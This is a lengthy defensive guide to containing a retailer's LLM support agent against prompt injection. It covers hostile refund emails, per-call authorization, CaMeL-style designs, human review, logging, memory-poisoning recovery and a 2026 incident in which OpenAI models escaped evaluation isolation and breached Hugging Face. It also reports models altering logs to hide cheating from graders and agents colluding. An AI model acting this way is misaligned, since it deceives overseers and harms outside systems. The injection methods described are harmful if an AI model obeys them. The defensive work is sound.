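The attacker can try again and name the card he paid with. That call passes all five stages, because ScopeGate's ceiling is a fixed number for each tool and $2,000 doesn't exceed it. The retailer needs to calculate the ceiling from the order records instead, by subtracting anything already refunded from what the customer paid. The attacker can then get back no more than $15, which he could have had anyway by claiming the mug was broken.

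The check also needs a running total for each order to catch the split refund for the sofa. The idempotency stage wouldn't catch it, because the software would normally give each request its own key. The software could also fill in the card itself instead of taking it from the model.

#### Where the policy comes from

The policy, including its lists of allowed values, must not come from the model, or an attacker could change it along with the call. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation, so that nothing the model does can loosen it. A running total of refunds changes during a conversation, but this is safe because each refund reduces the amount left to pay out.

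Progent, another system that checks tool calls, takes the risk he warns against. Fixed software applies its rules, but a language model writes them and can update them as the agent works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tests whether injected text can get the model to widen the rules by presenting a malicious action as a necessary step that somebody has already approved. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for ordinary injections against Progent and 25.8% with no defence.

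The attempt against Progent therefore failed, but the test used one small model and one hand-written attack. The researchers suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The retailer has no reason to take the risk, because its refund rules are short enough for a person to write.

#### How good is the evidence?

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate, a check on a model's tool calls, with 48 prepared calls that should fail, including altered account numbers, misspelt tool names, strange amounts and missing keys. The final version allowed none of them. He then had a language model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, 9 malformed calls and 2 legitimate ones, and ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls. In a simulated payments agent, three models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials,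 and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

These are small tests by one author of his own software, with simulated payments. ScopeGate returns the same answer to the same call every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a call and needs an input that nobody thought of, like NaN. The usual calculation, by which 29 failures out of 29 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, is better suited to a model, which may respond differently to the same email on different days. For ScopeGate, reading the code gives the best evidence that no such input remains, and its decision procedure is only about 20 lines long.

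The evidence on legitimate calls is weaker. ScopeGate allowed all ten, but a sample that small is compatible with it wrongly refusing as many as a quarter of such calls. The retailer can get a much better estimate by running last month's genuine refunds through ScopeGate before deploying it.

The check also covers only the tools connected to it. If a developer later adds a store-credit tool that calls the payments service directly, the model can use it without any check.

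### Separating the plan from the data

ScopeGate lets the model read anything and then checks its requests. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, instead tries to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to find the price in a repair firm's latest email and send it to the customer with the damaged sofa. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

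1. A *privileged* model reads the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the price, looks up the customer's address and sends her the price.
2. Conventional software called an interpreter runs the program.
3. To extract the price, the interpreter calls a *quarantined* model, which reads the email but has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
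4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it compares the tags with the operator's policy and allows or refuses the call.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model can only return text in place of the price, and the program has no step that forwards a customer list.

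The tags deal with an attacker who changes the values instead of the steps. If the program also took the recipient's address from the email, the attacker could substitute his own and receive whatever the assistant sent. The address would carry a tag showing that it came from an outside email, so the policy could refuse to send private data to it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that such policies are hard to write for agents that operate a computer by clicking, because the effect of a click depends on what is under it.

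CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and managing email. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. The designers also found leaks. For example, an attacker may be able to trigger an error and learn something from the program stopping. And CaMeL doesn't try to prevent false text, so the repair firm's email could still make the assistant send the customer a wrong price.

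#### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

An agent can plan most of AgentDojo's tasks before it reads anything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted only six that required the agent to change its plan along the way. Its own 60 tasks all require this, for example because a checkout page has an instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models in the paper's main comparison.

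The benchmark is meant to be hard for designs like CaMeL. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which made it harder because CaMeL normally relies on that confirmation for permission to act on untrusted text. The score of zero shows that CaMeL's 77% came from tasks that suited it, but it doesn't mean that CaMeL is useless.

The invented support agent has a more basic problem, because CaMeL trusts only the person making the request, and the agent's requests come from strangers. If the privileged model read customers' emails, an attacker could ask it to write a malicious program. CaMeL would suit the manager who asks for goodwill payments based on saved notes, because the request comes from a trusted person and only the notes are untrusted.

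#### Later versions

Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any of it runs. CaMeL decides on one tool call at a time, so it may not detect a missing approval until the last step, after the agent has done the earlier work. Their extension to CaMeL maps every path the program could take and looks for any that break a rule, such as a retailer's requirement that a manager approve refunds above $2,000 before they are issued. If it finds one, it describes the path to the model, which tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the extension sometimes rejects a safe program.

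*SPA* (2026) extends the approach to agents that keep information between requests. Stored items keep their labels when a later request uses them, and the planning model doesn't see their contents. The support agent's notes need this treatment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) rebuilds part of CaMeL on a formally verified interpreter and reports further holes in CaMeL's defences. It also reports that some tasks were impossible without loosening the protection, though its system makes developers state where they loosen it. The paper tests the system only on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

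TACIT, the system in which a compiler checks the agent's programs, has the most encouraging results. Odersky and colleagues ran 131 attempts to extract secrets against each of two models, and with TACIT on, no secret appeared in the agent's output. With it off, one model leaked secrets in 1.5% of attempts and the other in 8.4%. On simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Scores on a coding benchmark fell slightly.

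To use TACIT, a company needs about 1,000 lines of shared code in the programming language Scala and a few hundred more for each kind of task. The shared code depends on an experimental feature of Scala, so a small team might struggle to maintain it. TACIT guarantees only that an action is permitted, not that it is correct.

### A design for the support agent

General-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can say in advance what they will need to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building narrower ones. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

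| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
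| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and handles its answers without reading them | Change those answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL, before it reads untrusted data | Change the data the program handles |
| Context-minimization | The software deletes the user's text before the model writes its reply | Influence whatever happens before the deletion |

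One of their case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They propose action-selector and context-minimization for it, and the same pair suits the support agent:

1. The model reads the email and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "damaged item", and one of the sender's own order numbers.
2. Conventional software looks up the order and applies the refund rules. It pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to staff.
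3. The software removes the email from the prompt. A new call to the model writes the reply from the category and the outcome alone.

In this design, the hidden text claiming a $2,000 refund can only affect which category the model chooses. The attacker might get his email treated as a damage claim, but he could have done that by lying. He can't influence the reply, because the model that writes it never sees his email. The software must also keep that model from seeing other text that customers write, such as delivery instructions, and any notes based on their emails.

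Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call action-selector agents immune to prompt injection. This is true of hostile text in tool results, because the model never reads those results. A customer's email can still make the model choose any action on the list, so the retailer should list only actions it would let that customer take herself.

The retailer gives up some quality of service, because the replies can't refer to details in the customer's story and staff have to handle any question that fits no category. A model that has a backdoor or makes a mistake could still write a bad reply in the third step, so the retailer should use fixed wording for anything about safety. The paper offers reasoned designs and case studies, but doesn't measure how well the designs work or how many customers would be dissatisfied.

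### People as a safeguard

Many of these designs send difficult cases to a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can make a harmful command look harmless. Even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice that an agent they are using has been compromised. In the study, 303 participants did realistic tasks with an agent's help, in nine scenarios that included hiring, healthcare and software development. In one, the participant had to choose the best job applicant, and a hidden note in an applicant's CV biased the agent's advice. In another, a malicious email took over an email assistant, which stole data and deleted the evidence. The researchers presented the scenarios as ordinary work so that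 participants wouldn't be looking for an attack.

Only 8.6% of the participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Beforehand, 75.3% felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than other people. The researchers think these experts focused on whether the agent's process looked right and overlooked its output.

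The retailer's reviewers might miss less than 90% of bad refunds, because the researchers designed the attacks to be hard to see and the participants were trying to finish a job rather than check one. An employee who reviews refund claims all day also knows that some customers lie. But the paid testers in Anthropic's study saw an explicit request, and few refused it. Together, the two studies are good reason not to treat a reviewer as a reliable barrier.

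The design of the approval step matters too. Li, Dai and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because a warning made it seem open about its risks. Effective warnings interrupted the task and made it easy to check the facts. For a refund, the approval screen could stop the reviewer and show the customer's photograph beside the order record, instead of adding a line of small print above the "approve" button. Over 90% of the participants who became aware of the risk said the experience had made them more cautious. The retailer could run similar exercises with its own staff, though any caution they report may not last.

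The number of approval requests matters as much as the screen staff review them on. Suppose conventional software settles small claims and 300 larger ones a day go to staff. Reviewing them takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each, but ten hours at two minutes each, which is more realistic for someone who looks at the photograph. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) suggests asking a person only when the software can't establish that an action complies with the policy, and measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than a given number of approvals. If an agent finishes 90% of its cases without approval, staff can examine the rest properly much more easily.

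The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a compromised model could exempt a refund it issues from approval.

The retailer should also limit what a reviewer can approve, so that approval is an extra check and can't override the software's limits. For example, if the software never pays out more than the customer spent, even when a manager has clicked "approve", a manager who believes a lie about a $15 mug can lose only $15.

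### Isolation, credentials and versions

Per-call authorization doesn't protect the retailer if an attacker can bypass it. The support agent should run in an environment that can reach only the tool runner and the model's supplier, so that malicious code in a model's files, for example, can't contact the payments service directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance also recommends keeping high-risk agents in separate environments and preventing them from altering their logs.

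Isolation matters more when agents pass messages to each other. Matsuoka works through an example, with assumed figures, in which a hostile instruction spreads between two kinds of agent. Neither kind alone would spread it fast enough to keep it going, but when both are present, each infected agent infects about 1.09 others on average, so the infection grows. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store cuts that average to 0.38, and the infection dies out.

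Credentials should be limited in scope and expire quickly. The agencies recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job is complete. The tool runner, which holds the refund credential, could request a new one for each approved refund, valid for one order and five minutes. It should never expose the credential to the model. A thief who copied the credential would have at most five minutes to use it, and only on that order.

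The retailer should also pin the model, which means staying on one named version until the team chooses to change it. A supplier's update then can't alter the agent's behaviour before the team has tested the new version. The agencies recommend keeping a way to return to a version known to work. However, a pinned model keeps any backdoor it has, and an old version misses later improvements in resisting injection.

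### What containment costs

The clearest evidence on lost function comes from the AgentDyn benchmark. Li, Wen and colleagues tested several defences on its open-ended tasks. These are some of their results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55% | 52% | 28% |
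| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Tool Filter (removes tools that seem unnecessary) | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent (rules for each call) | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT (a plan with room for changes) | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defences that stopped nearly all the attacks also kept the agent from doing most of its work. Some of their apparent security therefore came from the agent doing so little. Filters did badly because the benchmark includes helpful instructions from outsiders, which PIGuard often mistook for attacks. Customers' emails often contain instructions like these, for example "please send the replacement to my office".

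These results probably overstate what the retailer would lose. The average task involved 33 tools, and the researchers attribute much of Progent's loss to the difficulty of setting permissions for so many. The support agent has few tools and does much the same thing every day, so a person can write its rules. The researchers used a standard attack that they describe as weak against the newest models, so the last column isn't a good guide to security.

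These defenses vary widely in how much delay and computation they add. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task because a model kept revising the rules. TACIT's compiler checks a typical program in less than a second. A fixed rule such as ScopeGate's needs no model calls. For the retailer, the longest delay will be the wait for a person, which the customer with the $340 coffee machine will notice.

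Upkeep is easier to underestimate. Every new tool, refund rule or sales promotion can make the policy wrong. If it becomes too strict, honest customers go without refunds and staff look for ways around it. According to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, agents can gain access they were never meant to have if nobody removes old entries. Systems that track where data came from also need someone to label each source correctly. One of them, FIDES, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

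The retailer can reduce this work by calculating limits from records it already keeps. For example, a rule that a refund can't exceed the amount paid needs no editing when prices change. Rules that do need editing should have an owner, and every change should require a second person's agreement.

### When not to use an agent

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most companies would like. They also tell organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value. They suggest starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access gradually. They put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

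Containment changes how risky a task is. An agent that can issue $2,000 refunds unchecked is high-risk. An agent that can only sort emails into categories, while software pays small claims to the original card, is much closer to what the agencies have in mind. Customer data is harder to deal with, because names, addresses and purchases remain sensitive however few of them the model sees.

The retailer could handle refunds for damaged goods without a model. Once software checks the order, the card and the amount, the model only has to work out from an email that the customer is reporting damage. A web form can collect the same information. The customer logs in, chooses the order, ticks "arrived damaged" and uploads a photograph, and the same refund rules apply. The form also solves the problem of forged sender addresses, and hidden text has no effect on it.

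Some customers will send emails instead of using the form, and many will have questions that no form would cover. The retailer could therefore handle refunds through the form and use the model, without a refund tool, to answer general questions and sort the remaining emails. It should give the model a refund tool only if enough customers refuse to use the form to justify the cost of the checks and the staff needed to run them.

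## Testing the design, detecting a compromise and recovering

Suppose many customers ignore the web form, and the retailer decides to give its support agent a refund tool after all. The agent can refund up to $50 per order, only to the card used for the purchase, and larger claims go to an employee. The software pays out no more than $15,000 a day in total. A single coding mistake could defeat any of these limits, so the team needs to test them.

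### Replacing the model with a script

In the most direct test, the team replaces the model with a script that simulates a compromised model by sending the tool runner the most harmful calls the team can think of. Calls that break a rule should fail. For the worst calls that the rules permit, the team checks that the total damage stays within its worst-case loss bound.

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) calls this method "Assume-Compromise Evaluation". When Fokou tested with real models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request whether or not the safeguards were on, so the results gave no information about the safeguards. Fokou then bypassed the models and sent 280 harmful calls directly. The safeguards blocked 277 of them and allowed all 50 legitimate calls. A stricter setting blocked all 280 but also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate calls.

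The first version of the rules did worse because it left some password files and system files unprotected. Fokou added rules to cover them before measuring the final results. Finding such gaps is the main benefit of the test. But because Fokou adjusted the rules to fit these cases, new attacks might succeed more often than the result of 277 out of 280 suggests. All three misses were calls that a language model had judged harmless.

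For the support agent, the team might start with these five tests:

| What the script does | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Requests a $15 refund for a mug, to a card the customer has never used at the shop | The software refuses and records the refusal |
| Requests two $50 refunds on one $340 order | The software pays the first and sends the second to staff |
| Requests $50 refunds on 400 real orders within an hour | The software pays 300, then stops all payouts and alerts staff |
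| Looks up a stranger's order while handling a customer's email | The software refuses, with the same message as for an order that doesn't exist |
| Saves a note that a manager has approved this customer's claims, then requests $340 in a new session | The software labels the note with the customer's identity and still sends the request to staff |

The third test should end with a loss of $15,000, because the rules allow those refunds until the daily cap stops them. If the loss is higher, the team's worst-case figure was wrong.

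The team should run the tests on a copy of the system with a simulated payments service, and reset the records before each test, since one refund changes how much the next can pay. It should also check the payments service's own records, in case the tool runner reports a refusal but the money moves anyway. The tests should include some honest claims, such as the one for the cracked $340 coffee machine, to check that they still reach an employee.

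### What each kind of test proves

Testing whether an attacker can fool the model answers a different question. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the two. In a simplified version of his notation, a request *q* causes harm under a set of permissions *p* when

$$H(q,p) = C(q) \times E(q,p) = 1$$

*C* is 1 if the request goes beyond what the user's task allows, and *E* is 1 if the system carries it out. Testing the model measures *C*, while the script sets *C* to 1 and measures *E*.

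Hagverdiyev gave five small models 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, with hostile text in the material they had to read. He recorded each model's next request and sent that same request to the service under four sets of permissions. With broad permissions, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model, but it carried out none with any of the three narrower sets.

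The narrower permissions didn't make the models harder to fool. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the service carried out 1,649 of them under broad permissions. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, so they don't count as requests that the narrower permissions stopped. Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task himself, and a company that wrote them less carefully might not reduce the number carried out to zero.

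A low attack success rate helps the retailer estimate how often its limits will be needed, but only for one version of the model. Passing the script test shows that the limits stop the calls in the script, whichever model is connected. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that a defence that survives total compromise of the agent gains nothing from evidence that compromise is difficult.

That is true only where software can enforce a limit. For unsafe replies and convincing false claims, the retailer still depends on the model's judgement, so it needs both kinds of test.

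### What to log, and where to keep it

If a limit fails or the model does harm within the rules, investigators will depend on the logs. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) points out that prompt injection and ordinary mistakes are hard to tell apart afterwards without a record of what the agent saw and did. The support agent's log should include:

| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
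| The full prompt, with the source of each passage | Who could have influenced the model? |
| The model's replies and tool calls, with their arguments | What did it try to do? |
| Every decision to allow or refuse a call | Which limits held? |
| The credential used for each action | What access should the team revoke? |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and refund rules | Did the problem start with a change? |
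| Every note the software saved or loaded | Which other sessions might be affected? |

These records should share a case number. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes investigations that fail because the logs are incomplete, are scattered across systems, or can be altered.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends recording the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can give investigators leads. But a compromised model may write misleading reasoning, so investigators should rely more on the tool runner's records.

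The log has to be stored where the model can't change it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite. The retailer's software should send its records to a separate server, through an account that can add entries but can't edit or delete them.

Fokou's system also makes tampering visible with a hash chain. The software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry together with the previous fingerprint:

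$$h_i = \mathrm{Hash}(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry. If somebody alters Tuesday's entries, the fingerprints from Tuesday onwards no longer match. An intruder who controlled the log server could recalculate all of them, so the retailer should copy the latest fingerprint to another system every day.

OpenAI has seen some of its models try to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors used.

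### Signs that someone is refining an attack

David C expects attackers to need several attempts to get an attack right, so failed tool calls can expose one at an early stage. The retailer's staff might look for:

- several refused calls linked to the same customer, card or delivery address
- emails from different customers that are nearly identical except for one reworded sentence
- requested amounts that approach the limit, such as $2,000, then $500, then $50
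- a call refused for naming the wrong card, followed by a similar call with the right one
- calls to tools that don't exist.

Refused calls make better alerts than suspicious wording because they produce fewer false alarms. At about 10,000 emails a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of honest emails produces about 100 false alarms a day. With one serious attack a day, more than 99% of the alerts would be false, and staff would probably start ignoring them. If the model makes a mistake in one email per thousand and the software refuses every resulting call, staff have only about ten refusals a day to review.

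Some attacks produce no refusals, for example because the attacker has practised on another copy of the same model or already knows the trigger for a backdoor. The retailer should therefore also compare refunds by product, customer and week with their usual levels.

The script can test detection too. Every few months, the team could run it against the live system using test accounts, without warning the staff on call, and measure how long they take to stop it. The team could then use the measured response time in the worst-case loss calculation instead of a guess.

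### The privacy cost of full logs

At 10,000 emails a day, 90 days of full prompts contain 900,000 emails. They include names, addresses, purchases and anything else customers mentioned, such as an illness. Even if the retailer restricted the order tool to one customer at a time, the log could still let any developer search everyone's data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends logging selectively and controlling who can read the logs.

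The retailer could keep tool calls, refusals and version numbers for a year but delete full prompts after 30 days. Reading a prompt could require a case number and a second person's approval. But a hostile note saved in January may do no harm until April, after the email it came from has been deleted. To avoid this, the retailer could keep an email for as long as any note based on it exists.

Customers may also have a legal right to have their data deleted, which is a problem if nobody can alter the log. One solution is to store the emails separately and put only their fingerprints in the hash chain. The retailer can then delete an email without breaking the chain.

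### Recovery

Researchers have paid much less attention to recovery than to prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature, of which 14 corrected a compromised state and 2 dealt with recovery. So the retailer will have to take most of its recovery plan from ordinary incident response.

Suppose an employee notices on Monday morning that the agent has paid 200 refunds of $50 for the same kettle. Each refund went to the original card for a real order, so the software allowed it. Nobody knows yet that a customer's email led the model to save the note "no photograph needed for claims" in the kettle's product file. Other people have since heard that claims for this kettle always succeed.

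1. *Stop the agent's actions.* The employee turns off the refund tool in the tool runner, where the model can't turn it back on. New emails wait for staff. Before changing anything else, the team copies the logs, notes and settings as evidence. Anyone on call should be allowed to do this without asking a manager, since a false alarm only delays some refunds.

2. *Revoke credentials.* The team cancels the credentials for refunds and order lookups, along with any password that has appeared in a prompt or in the agent's mailbox. It also looks for accounts created during the attack and for keys that could create new credentials, because these would still work after the old credentials were cancelled.

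3. *Reverse transactions.* Staff cancel payments that haven't gone through, stop replacement goods and review the 200 claims, some of which may be honest. Fokou's system saves a copy of a file before the agent changes or deletes it, and the retailer could do the same with order records. Nobody can unsend an email, though. If the agent has told customers that a faulty kettle is safe, staff should phone them before they try to recover any money.

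4. *Clear contaminated memory.* The team removes the kettle note and everything based on it.

5. *Restore a known model version.* The team returns to a version of the model, system prompt and refund rules that it has tested, then runs the script again. If it suspects a backdoor, it should choose a model from another source, since an earlier version from the same supplier might have the same backdoor.

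6. *Find the source.* The logs show which sessions loaded the note, which session saved it, and which email the model was reading at the time. Until the team has found that email and closed the route it used, it should leave the refund tool off.

#### Why clearing memory is difficult

Deleting the original note may not be enough, because copies can remain in summaries, search indexes, shared stores and logs (*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026). Marking a note as invalid may not work either. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five agent-memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then tested whether an agent would still act on the old one.

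Systems failed in three ways. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid, one recorded it but didn't pass that information to the application, and others made the record visible but still returned the policy. Under some settings, two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than two out of five trials. The old policies came from the organisation itself, not an attacker, but a system could return a hostile note marked as invalid in the same way.

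The retailer should therefore delete the note from the agent's memory and keep the only copy with the evidence. It should then search for the kettle as the agent would and check that the note no longer appears. If the team can't tell which notes are affected, it can delete them all and rebuild what it needs from the order records.

#### Why restarting the model may not help

If the team had restarted the model on Monday and done nothing else, the next email about the kettle would have loaded the same note. The study *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that poisoned memories keep influencing an agent across sessions until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory store.

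A compromise can also survive in stolen credentials, the model's weights, or another agent that resends the hostile instruction. Matsuoka adds that an agent with access to the backups could damage them, and that restoring a contaminated backup would bring the instruction back.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

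The response shows how hard it can be to recognise and end a compromise. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June that responders correctly traced to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day. On 19 July, a different model used key material left behind by the earlier activity to regain administrator access.

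OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access as early as late May. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

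OpenAI drew these security lessons:

- No single control should be treated as fully reliable. Each security goal needs several independent controls, and the company's new design allows for the compromise of any workload, service or machine.
- One successful test isn't enough, because a few unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly.
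- Monitoring has to cover internal tests as well as products. The systems that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight.
- Responders need clear authority to stop a run. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

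#### An ordinary failure or a new kind of threat?

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the incident as an ordinary failure of isolation and incident response. The agents ran in separate environments but shared a service they could all reach, which defeated much of the separation. Security engineers have long designed such environments on the assumption that something will eventually break out, but Horatau argues that OpenAI didn't. In *OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026), Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep likewise blames the people who lowered the safeguards and kept the experiment running after the warnings.

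OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Muncaster reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that over 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

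Horatau has the better explanation of what failed. OpenAI's remedies are mostly established, such as least privilege, separation and independent layers of defence, and OpenAI itself writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The company also has some interest in emphasising how new the threat was, since a new threat makes its mistakes look less avoidable.

But the incident does undermine some assumptions that a competent team might have written into its threat model. The attack came from the workload itself, with no outside attacker. Agents on separate tasks worked together, so a team couldn't treat them as independent risks. They also found previously unknown flaws and combined them quickly, leaving responders less time. A team can keep its existing threat-modelling methods, but it needs to change these assumptions.

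The lesson about independence still applies to support agent sessions that share a product file, as in the kettle example. The agent isn't a hacking system, though, and the retailer shouldn't expect it to attack another company.

### When to reopen the threat model

Microsoft recommends reviewing threat models often. A regular date helps, but the retailer should also reopen its threat model whenever one of these things changes:

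| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent can issue store credit | Whether the daily cap includes credit, and whether the script tests the new tool |
| A new data source | The prompt includes product reviews | Who can write reviews, and what the model can do after reading one |
| A new model version | The model can read text in customers' photographs | Whether photographs now count as a source of instructions, and how the version performs under attack |
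| More autonomy | The agent contacts customers about late parcels without waiting for an email | What could start an unwanted action, and who would notice |

Small changes can matter as much as new features. If the retailer raises the automatic refund limit from $50 to $200, it needs no new tool and the diagram stays the same, but each successful false claim can cost four times as much.

When a threat model is out of date, it often doesn't match the logs. A program could list every tool, credential and source of text in the support agent's records once a week and compare the list with the diagram. If the list includes "text from photograph" and the diagram doesn't, somebody has changed the product without updating the threat model. The team should also investigate if the script gets an unexpected result, if losses exceed the supposed maximum, or if an incident matches nothing in the risk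 register.

Staff may be the first to see behaviour that contradicts the threat model, and they may explain it away. OpenAI intended its agents to work separately, but the responders in June found evidence that they were communicating. After an observation like that, the team should stop the activity while it works out which assumption was wrong, even if nobody has found any damage yet.
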